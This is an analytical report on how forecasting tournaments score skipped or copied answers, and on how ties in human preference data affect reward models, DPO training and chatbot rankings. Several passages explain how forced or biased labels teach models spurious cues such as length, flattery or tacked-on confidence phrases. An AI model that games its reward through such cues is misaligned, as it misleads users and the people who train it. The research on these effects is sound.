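Most tournaments measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower scores are better. For a yes/no question, the one-outcome form is (p − d)², where p is the forecast probability that the event will happen, and d is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The original, two-outcome form of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". It is always twice the one-outcome score, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Improving the Computation of Brier Scores for Evaluating Expert-Elicited Judgements* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2021) gives both formulas. The original form also works for questions with more than two possible answers. The scores below use the one-outcome form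 unless the text says otherwise.

Suppose an event has a true probability of q and a forecaster reports r. The expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero when r equals q. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

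The first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecaster's skill. It is 0.09 for an event with a 90 percent chance, 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. A forecaster who wrongly says 75 percent for events with a 90 percent chance will average about 0.11, while one who correctly says 60 percent for less predictable events will average 0.24.

### How skipping improves an average

A proper score encourages honest forecasts on the questions people answer, but doesn't encourage them to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions forecasters should skip to get a low average score. A forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every event with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly.

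| Average score so far | Events to skip | Forecasts that raise the average whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10–90% | 30–70% |
| 0.16 | 20–80% | 40–60% |
| 0.21 | 30–70% | 46–54% |

A forecaster who averages 0.16 and honestly says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so that answer is certain to make their record look worse. An exam's marking scheme sets the same threshold for answering for everybody, but here the threshold gets stricter as the forecaster's record improves. The best forecasters therefore gain the most from skipping uncertain questions, which may be where organizers need them most.

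### Comparing each forecaster with the others

One remedy is to subtract the other forecasters' error on the same question, so that nobody loses marks merely because an event was unpredictable. But averaging these differences gives forecasters a new reason to skip questions. If everyone else gives an event a 5 percent chance and one forecaster knows it is impossible, a forecast of 0 percent beats the others by only 0.0025, or 0.005 in the two-outcome form. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so this correct and useful forecast would lower a good forecaster's average.

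Adding up the differences instead of averaging them solves that problem, because a small gain still raises the total. But it also rewards copying. If two others say 60 and 80 percent and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Someone who copies the midpoint, 70 percent, scores 0.09 and beats that average by 0.01 without knowing anything about the event. This always works when forecasts differ, because the squared error of the average forecast is smaller than the average of the individual squared errors.

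Copied forecasts fill in skipped questions but add no information. They can make a pooled forecast worse, because people who copy many forecasts seldom update them, so outdated figures dilute newer ones. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster in 2021 on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months.

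Metaculus has since changed its rules. According to its *Scores FAQ*, tournaments now use a "peer score", which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. The logarithmic score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who says 80 percent when everyone else says 60 gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80 percent, that forecaster gains about nine points on average.

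A skipped question scores zero, and rank depends on the weighted total. If a person's total is positive, their share of the prize money is proportional to its square, so someone with twice as many points gets four times as much money. This gives people who expect to beat the others a strong reason to answer everything. People who expect to do worse could copy the crowd's median forecast, which beats most individuals, so Metaculus hides the median at the start of many tournament questions.

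### Filling in the missing forecasts

Organizers can also score a skipped question as if the forecaster had given a default answer. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, uses 50 percent as the default. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark, reports that an AI system must answer at least 95 percent of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the organizers fill in any it skips.

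A system that averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and leaves 5 percent blank would score about 0.108 overall. That penalty is substantial at the top of the table. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* came out, human superforecasters led ForecastBench with 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103, a gap of 0.017.

Forecasters who know the true probabilities never gain by leaving such a blank, because their expected score, q(1 − q), is never more than 0.25. Overconfident forecasters could gain if they knew they were overconfident. Someone who says 90 percent about events that happen 60 percent of the time averages a score of 0.33 and would do better leaving blanks. The rule is less fair to people than to AI systems, because it treats a person who ran out of time as if they had been completely unsure. It also worsens people's scores most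 on the easiest questions, where they would probably have scored far below 0.25.

Dharmarathne and colleagues recommend multiple imputation. A model fills each blank several times with plausible forecasts, and the analyst calculates a score from each completed set and combines the scores. The variation between the sets shows how much the missing answers matter. The method usually assumes that, given the available data, answers are missing at random. But as the researchers note, experts often answer only the questions they feel comfortable with. If they would have done unusually badly on the others, the method will overstate their accuracy.

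### Adjusting for difficulty

Some researchers estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for an American intelligence forecasting tournament starting in 2011, used standardized scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives the formula, which subtracts the average error of everyone who forecast the question from the forecaster's own error, then divides the result by the standard deviation of everyone's errors. Because the average includes only people who chose to answer, a good forecaster looks ordinary on a question that only good forecasters attempted.

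ForecastBench had to adjust its scores once its entrants were no longer all answering the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* says plain Brier scores had worked until then. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. For these, Dominus reports, the main leaderboard subtracts the squared error of the market's forecast from the entrant's, so an adjusted score of zero means the entrant did as well as the market.

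The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have been resolved. Their error on these was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, so their adjusted score was −0.017. An AI system called Cassi scored −0.022, but on different questions, and the margins of error overlap heavily. In July 2026 the benchmark's organizers announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment had already objected in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that such comparisons are partly extrapolated, because the humans and the AI systems never faced the same questions. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome.

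Dominus found that when the market's error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's error was only about 0.07 higher. Subtracting the market's full error therefore gives forecasters too much credit on questions where the market's error was large. A plain average has the opposite bias and favors people who answer easy questions. In this case the mix of questions made almost no difference, changing the superforecasters' adjusted score by an estimated 0.0006.

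The simplest solution is to give everyone the same questions. Metaculus has done this in four quarterly tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. The professionals won all four by a large margin and were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

Item-response models, which Lizotte and Sidman used to correct political quizzes for guessing, estimate people's skill and question difficulty together. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted the approach to probability forecasts and illustrated it with data from the Good Judgment Project. But these models need many answers to each question, so they are least reliable for the questions people tend to skip. Most also don't account for why people skip questions. If two people have the same record on the questions they answered, but one skipped every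 unfamiliar question, a model fitted only to their answers will rate them as equally skilled.

### What question choice reveals about skill

The choice of questions can be evidence about the forecaster. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a model of this kind to use both people's forecasts and the questions they selected. They found that good forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tended to select more questions than bad forecasters did, and that question selection provided useful information beyond the forecasts themselves. Bennett adds that highly accurate forecasters choose questions across a wide range of topics.

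Good forecasters skipped fewer questions than weak forecasters, which suggests that they weren't mainly protecting a low average. They seem more like strong exam candidates, who leave fewer blanks because they know more. Motivation could also explain the pattern, since people who enjoy forecasting probably answer more questions and research each one more carefully.

The finding doesn't mean that people would become more accurate if organizers required them to answer more questions. It might also stop being true if organizers counted the number of questions answered toward people's ratings, because weak forecasters could then raise their ratings by answering everything. Merkle and colleagues see this incentive to answer as a possible benefit. It would improve coverage, the share of questions that receive enough answers to be pooled, but the extra answers might come from people who previously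 had good reason to skip.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

Bennett describes an attempt to improve coverage in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2017 to early 2020. Three research teams tried to beat a control group by combining human and computer forecasts of world events. Bennett belonged to one of them, SAGE.

In the last nine months of the competition, SAGE had 600 paid workers from Mechanical Turk each week. Each worker made five forecasts a week, two on questions that were new to them and three to update or confirm earlier forecasts. A typical question was whether Libya would set a date for elections by the end of November 2019.

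At first, people could choose any open question. After seven weeks, a quarter of the 111 questions had received 54 percent of SAGE's forecasts, and the control group's forecasts were almost as concentrated. Some questions had only about five forecasters after a week.

Much of the work on popular questions seemed wasted. The team simulated a limit of 75 forecasts per question on the 18 questions whose outcomes were known by then. The limit discarded about half of the forecasts but raised the error of the pooled forecast only from 0.378 to 0.381. Participants in an online discussion, *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, also thought that accuracy improves only slowly once a question has ten forecasters.

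From week 8, SAGE workers who wanted a new question could choose only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. By the end of the competition, the most popular quarter of questions had received 40 percent of SAGE's forecasts, compared with 47 percent of the control group's.

The next table shows the average daily error of the pooled human forecasts. These are two-outcome Brier scores, so always saying 50 percent on yes/no questions would score 0.5.

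| Choice of new questions | Questions | SAGE | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any open question (weeks 1–7) | 94 | 0.389 | 0.349 | +0.040 |
| Ten least answered (from week 8) | 295 | 0.319 | 0.345 | −0.026 |

SAGE went from being less accurate than the control group to being more accurate. But the Bayes factor for the change was 0.99, which is almost exactly neutral. By a conventional test, the change would be barely statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. The two measures differ because the Bayes factor compares "no change" with a range of possible changes, many much larger than the one observed. Either way, the evidence is too weak to settle whether the restriction helped.

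### Why a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret

Even a clear improvement would not have proved that the restriction caused it, because other things changed over the same period. SAGE gave more weight to people whose earlier forecasts had improved the pooled result, which it could do better as more outcomes became known. The workers also gained experience, and new people replaced those who left.

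The control group's error barely changed, so the later questions were probably not much easier overall. But they may have suited SAGE's workers or methods better. SAGE's poor start could also have been partly bad luck, in which case its results would probably have improved anyway.

Some questions were open both before and after week 8. Bennett assigned each one to the period in which it had been open longer and left out the forecasts from the other period, so some of the pooled forecasts in the comparison were based on fewer answers than SAGE had collected.

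A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) showed 270 novice forecasters a random menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions and asked each person to forecast three. People shown only three questions, who had no choice, felt they knew less about their topics than people who chose from 10 or more, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy.

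This result differs from the trivia experiments, in which people who chose their questions were more accurate. The reason may be that trivia players either remember an answer or don't, while forecasters can research a question after choosing it and nobody yet knows the outcome. The novices may also have known too little about any of the topics to choose well. The forecasting experiment lasted only one session and could have missed a small effect. It also measured individual accuracy, so it can't show whether spreading people more evenly across questions improves the pooled forecasts.

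Skipped questions matter less if computer forecasts can fill in for the missing people. SAGE had computer forecasts for 299 of its 399 questions. On their own, these were clearly worse than the control group's pooled forecasts, with an error of 0.416 against 0.327, but they were useful where human forecasts were scarce. One SAGE method counted the computer forecast as roughly six additional people. In a simulation, adding it to 20 percent of the control group's forecasts gave an error of 0.319, slightly better than using all of the human forecasts without it.

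### Assigning a question and forcing an answer

The restriction in week 8 limited which questions people could choose but did not force them to take a side, since they still had ten questions to pick from and could give any probability, including 50 percent. An organizer can assign a question and still accept a blank, or let people choose their questions and then require a yes or no. The SAGE results are therefore evidence about how to distribute people's effort, but little evidence about whether those who would rather abstain have useful judgments to give.

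Requiring everyone to forecast can make the group's average less accurate, even if people who know nothing can say 50 percent. Suppose five people know that an event has a 90 percent chance, and five others, who know nothing about it, each say 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.13. If the second group had skipped the question, the average would have been 90 percent and the expected squared error 0.09.

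SAGE reduced this problem by giving more weight to people with good records and moving the pooled forecasts slightly away from 50 percent. But neither correction can show whether a particular person who answered "50 percent" had studied the event and concluded that it could go either way, or had never heard of it. Only the first kind of forecast should pull the average towards 50.

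## Ties between two AI responses

A tie between two AI responses can be as hard to interpret as a forecast of 50 percent. Developers have often avoided the problem by leaving close pairs out of training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's raters for Llama 3 marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, but that Meta trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings.

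### What a forced label teaches a model

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to predict raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It can also be written with a strength λ for each response, which equals e raised to the power of the response's score:

P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

The formula leaves no room for a tie.

Suppose A and B are equally good and the reward model currently gives them the same score. A rater who has to choose picks A at random. Training then reduces the penalty −ln P(A), where P(A) is the probability the model gives to that choice. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when A leads by three points. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so training on this label alone would keep pushing the scores apart.

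If other raters label the same pair and the labels split evenly, their effects on the scores cancel out and the best-fitting gap is zero. When each pair has only one label, labels on similar pairs have to offset each other instead, and they won't if the guesses lean one way. If raters who can't tell the difference pick the longer response 60 percent of the time, the model fits their labels best by scoring the longer response ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

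### Two formulas that allow ties

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model with a number θ, which is at least 1 and sets how readily people declare a tie:

P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + θλ_B)(θλ_A + λ_B)]

As in signal detection theory, each rater has a private threshold, ln θ, and picks A only if A seems to lead by more than that. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

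If the responses are equally good, their strengths cancel, so each wins with probability 1/(1 + θ) and they tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). With θ = 2, all three outcomes have a probability of one third, so two thirds of these raters would name a winner.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970:

P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

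When two responses are equally good, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 1 again gives each outcome a probability of one third. The two formulas give different probabilities when one response is better.

| A's lead in score | Bradley–Terry: A, B | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2: A, tie, B | Davidson, ν = 1: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 73%, 27% | 58%, 27%, 16% | 51%, 31%, 19% |
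| 2 | 88%, 12% | 79%, 15%, 6% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

In Davidson's model, the odds of A against B among raters who choose are λ_A to λ_B, as in Bradley–Terry. A developer whose raters behave this way can drop the ties and still estimate the gap between the two responses correctly, though from less data. In the Rao–Kupper model, the raters who choose are those with the stronger impressions, so dropping the ties makes the gap look too large.

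Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on the resulting labels understates every gap. The table shows each method's estimate of a true one-point gap, given unlimited data.

| How raters decide on ties | Forced to choose, with coin tosses | Ties left out |
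|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The shrinkage depends on how often people declare ties. In the Rao–Kupper case, forcing a choice reduces small gaps by about 11 percent if people call a third of equal pairs ties, and by 44 percent if they call two thirds ties.

Deciding ties by coin toss can shrink the gap between two responses' reward scores but never reverses it, so the better response still scores higher. The size of the gap matters later because reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. Coin-toss labels would therefore mostly make training change the model less, whereas labels that favor longer responses would change it in the wrong direction.

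Liu, Ge and Zhu also show that each true gap corresponds to exactly one understated gap, so a developer can undo the shrinkage without collecting any ties. The correction requires knowing θ and assuming that each guess was equally likely to go either way. Their data can't confirm that assumption, because they used language models to label the ties and name the lack of human data as their main limitation.

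### Direct preference optimization

Most of the training experiments with ties use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model first. Instead, it treats the language model's own probabilities as a score:

reward(y) = β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The setting β controls how far the model can move from that copy. DPO subtracts B's reward from A's to get a margin, puts the margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the rater's choice more probable. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the margin is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, and the formula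 predicts that 53 percent of raters will pick A.

Before the first update, the model and its copy are identical, so every margin is zero. DPO then raises the probability of whichever response has the "winner" label and lowers the probability of the other, even if the two are equally good.

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a common training dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. Two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain the same facts, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. The dataset still lists one as preferred and the other as rejected. The preferred answer ends with the words "Confidence: 95%", so a model trained with DPO could learn from this pair to add such phrases.

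Guo and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with a Rao–Kupper one. Under this formula, a tied pair causes no update while the margin between its two responses is zero, and training reduces any margin that appears. They trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on sets of 20,000 comparisons in which up to 30 percent were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. Their version predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO. It also did better on datasets with no ties, so some of the gain seems to come from the formula's threshold, which requires the preferred response to have a clear lead, rather than from the ties.

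### Feeding tied pairs to DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both formulas. In their main experiments, on translation and summarization, a computer generated eight responses to each prompt and scored them. The two with the closest scores became a tied pair, so no person declared any of these ties.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the quality of its output. With the same pairs, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions reached about the same quality as DPO trained only on clear preferences, and they stayed closer to the original model.

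The DPO formula shows why training on ties keeps a model close to the original. If the margin between A and B is zero, then π(A)/π(B) equals π_ref(A)/π_ref(B), where π_ref is the original model. So if the original model was ten times as likely to write A as B, a tie teaches the new model to keep that ratio, not to write both equally often.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could detect ties among new Chinese–English translations. They used a rule based on the Rao–Kupper model to classify each pair as clear or tied according to its margin. These are the results with β at 0.1.

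| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | All pairs | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs added | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, tied pairs added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 1.3 |

The most striking figure is the margin of 13 in the last column of the first row, which corresponds to a chance of less than one in 400,000 that a rater would pick the lower-scored response. DPO was trained without tied pairs, yet it produced extreme margins between translations of nearly equal quality. Leaving ties out of the data therefore avoids arbitrary labels but does not make the model give equally good responses similar scores.

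The Davidson version did about as well under its own rule, classifying 73.8 percent of pairs correctly. Both tie-aware versions had some advantage in this test, because the rule for classifying pairs matched the formula used in training. Their accuracy also depended heavily on β. At a β of 1.0, the Rao–Kupper version got 58.5 percent of pairs right and ordinary DPO with clear pairs got 50.1 percent.

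In later experiments, the tie-aware versions did better than DPO at the task itself. Chen explains in conference slides that the definition of a tie differed between experiments. In translation, a tied pair was one that automatic metrics ranked differently. For grade-school math, it was a random pair of answers to a problem on which all eight of the model's answers were correct. The math ties are the easiest to defend, since both answers are right. A pair on which two metrics disagree is closer to a dispute between raters, but training still treats the two translations as equal.

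### Small labelers that may decline to choose

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the boldest claim for allowing ties. It concludes that letting labelers declare a tie when they can't tell two responses apart matters more than using more capable labelers. The paper finds that such pairs are common even in standard benchmarks. Small AI models that could declare a tie on them produced better training data than large models or human experts forced to pick a winner.

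The labelers that abstained were small models, and the human experts had no tie option. The result therefore doesn't show that small models judge better than experts, who might have done best if they could have declared ties. The winning method also changed both the labels and how the model was trained on them, so some of the improvement may have come from the training method.

The method sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas can't distinguish the two, because they depend only on the difference between two scores. A zero margin preserves the balance between two dangerous answers just as it does between two helpful ones, although a developer would want the model to give neither of the dangerous answers.

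### Using ties to remove misleading cues

Random labels on equal pairs can be useful. An earlier ICML 2026 paper that shares some authors with *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes "tie training". This method adds pairs of equally good responses to ordinary DPO and picks the winner of each pair at random. It is meant to stop the model from relying on features, such as length or flattery, that are correlated with good responses in the training data but don't make them good.

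Suppose a model prefers the longer of two equally good responses by a margin of 2. If the random label favours the longer response, training widens the margin with a force of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model already gave that label a high probability. If the label favours the shorter response, training narrows the margin with a force of 0.88. The average is a push of 0.38 towards zero. Since the responses are equally good, quality contributes nothing to the margin, and only the preference for length shrinks.

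The earlier paper tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers then measured how often the model chose the better hotel when that correlation held, when it disappeared and when it was reversed.

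| Training data | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties that differed little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties that differed a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding more clear preferences would probably not have had the same effect. In a separate experiment with a simple neural network, accuracy under the reversed link stayed at about 25 percent as the number of clear preferences rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 percent by 32,000 pairs.

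Chen and colleagues saw quality fall when they added ties to ordinary DPO, but the ties also made the margins on equal pairs less extreme, reducing their standard deviation from 13.2 to 4.8. The hotel results suggest that adding ties helps mainly when conditions change after training, which a test on similar translations would not reveal.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth including. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward. Otherwise, its average effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between the two rewards, so it grows with the model's mistaken preference and then levels off. The paper therefore recommends choosing the ties with the largest margins, which a developer can find just by running the model. In its experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on misleading features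 about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

Nobody abstained in these studies. Moya and colleagues made their ties by taking a preferred response and changing only its irrelevant features, so they had good reason to believe the two versions were equal. There is less reason to believe this when a rater presses a tie button. If one of two medical answers gives the wrong drug dose, a rater who doesn't know the right dose may call them equal. A model that can identify the correct dose would have a large margin on that pair, so the selection rule would favor this mistaken tie, and training on it would weaken the model's preference for the correct dose.

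### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choice can reveal small differences that cautious raters would report as ties. Suppose response A leads response B by 0.2 points, enough that about 550 of 1,000 raters would choose A and 450 would choose B if forced to pick. If the responses were equal, a lead at least that large would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time. If the same raters could also declare a tie, and were cautious enough to do so for 90 percent of equal pairs, the Rao–Kupper model predicts about 60 votes for A, 41 for B and 899 ties. Equal responses would produce a lead at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

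This argument assumes that forced raters act on their faint impressions instead of guessing at random, as the subjects who judged small differences in weight did. It also depends on how often people use the tie button. If they press it for only a third of equal pairs, the tie option gives a slightly more precise estimate of a small gap, and an organizer would need about 18 percent more forced raters to match it. This is because a forced vote based on a slight inclination counts as much as one based on a strong impression, and a button that people use sparingly removes mainly the weakest votes. In the Rao–Kupper model, forcing becomes more precise once people call more than about 62 percent of equal pairs a tie. At 90 percent, an organizer who offers the tie option needs 2.8 times as many raters as one who forces a choice.

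Few developers would pay 1,000 people to compare the same two responses, but a reward model also learns from judgments pooled across different pairs. If raters choose the clearer response in 55 percent of many thousands of close comparisons, a model can learn that people value clarity, even though no single label is reliable. Discarding all the close pairs would remove that evidence.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, proves that forced votes cannot show how many people had a preference, as in the two-button example at the start of this report. It also shows that anonymous forced choices cannot show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Asking the same people again reveals how much persists, much as Converse's repeated interviews did, and letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. The researchers checked their proofs only on synthetic data.

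An organizer can also keep the ties and count each as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did. Liu, Pan and colleagues show why this can make training more efficient. If 80 percent of people would pick A when forced to choose, labels of 1 for A and 0 for B average 0.8, with a variance of 0.16. If 60 percent of raters instead choose A and the other 40 percent declare a tie, counted as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06.

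That benefit depends on the average staying the same when raters get a third option. It stays the same if they use "tie" for a mild preference or a real equality. If raters who would have guessed correctly choose "tie" because they feel unsure, the average moves towards 0.5 and the label understates A's advantage. In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, and replacing some clear pairs with tied ones also helped. One type of label gave the exact probability that people would prefer a response, which no human rater could supply.

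### What a draw means in a chatbot ranking

Public chatbot rankings provide a large number of ties declared by people, which most of the training studies lack. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them or declare a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three sets of these votes, covering 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 web searches and 30,000 questions about images. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes in each set were ties.

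Many ranking systems treat these ties like draws in chess. In the Elo system, a player with a 200-point lead should score 76 percent on average. A draw counts as 50 percent, so the stronger player loses rating points and the weaker one gains them, and repeated draws bring their ratings closer together.

Tang and colleagues tested whether this makes sense for chatbots. They went through the votes in order and used the current ratings to predict each result, including draws. Then they did the same without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, by an average of 0.5 to 3 percent depending on the system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

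The gains are small in absolute terms, with accuracy for the Bradley–Terry system on web searches rising from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Still, if draws were good evidence that two models were equally strong, discarding that third of the votes should have made the predictions worse.

Draws seem to depend more on the question. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 37 percent more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35 percent more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Two chatbots of very different ability will both name the capital of France correctly. A user who calls that a draw is right about the answers but learns almost nothing about the models, just as a teacher learns little about students from an exam question they all get right.

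The difference between two models' ratings had little connection with how often they drew. Even in the tenth of pairings with the largest rating differences, draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the Rao–Kupper model also predicts only a weak connection when the difference is modest. With θ = 2, a 100-point difference in Elo ratings lowers the expected share of draws from 33 to 31 percent. A 200-point difference lowers it to 25 percent, which would be noticeable in data of this size.

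Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems take the question into account. Ignoring draws would be cruder, because a draw between two strong models on a very hard problem provides information that a draw on an easy one doesn't. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes a more flexible ranking method that accepts ties and lets analysts use machine learning to estimate the scores. But no formula can distinguish users who found both answers equally good from users who couldn't judge them.

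## Raters with no settled view of an AI output, or several

A rater who has to score an AI response may have no view of it, or may think that more than one score is defensible. Either way, the dataset contains a single score that looks like any other. Researchers can look for raters with no view by asking the same person again, as Converse did with voters. This works less well for raters who find two scores defensible, because they may choose the same one each time.

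### Asking the same rater again

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to search two existing datasets for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

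The PluriHarms figure somewhat overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so a careful rater should have scored the two differently. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29 percent of people gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17 percent more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

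The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of their similar pairs, compared with 20 percent across all pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied at least 440 of the 683 pairs.

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which a person had scored identical replies from the same model to identical prompts. The scores in these 44 cases differed by an average of 35 points. In one case, a person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

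The researchers sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They classed 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, for which they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the user's question, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

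| Content of the prompt | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Confusion or carelessness | Unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about value judgments, but all 25 non-attitudes they identified concerned pleasantries or facts. They take the close match between content and category as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether the content could give anyone a preference, so their definition accounts for some of the match.

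The 57 percent is also a share of cases selected for their inconsistency, not of all ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how often raters lack a view. They add that other people might sort borderline cases differently, and that an absent preference can look the same as a very unstable one. The researchers did not test an "unsure" option, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the person who scored the greeting would have used one. That person may also have been comparing the greeting with other replies, which the coding scheme did not record.

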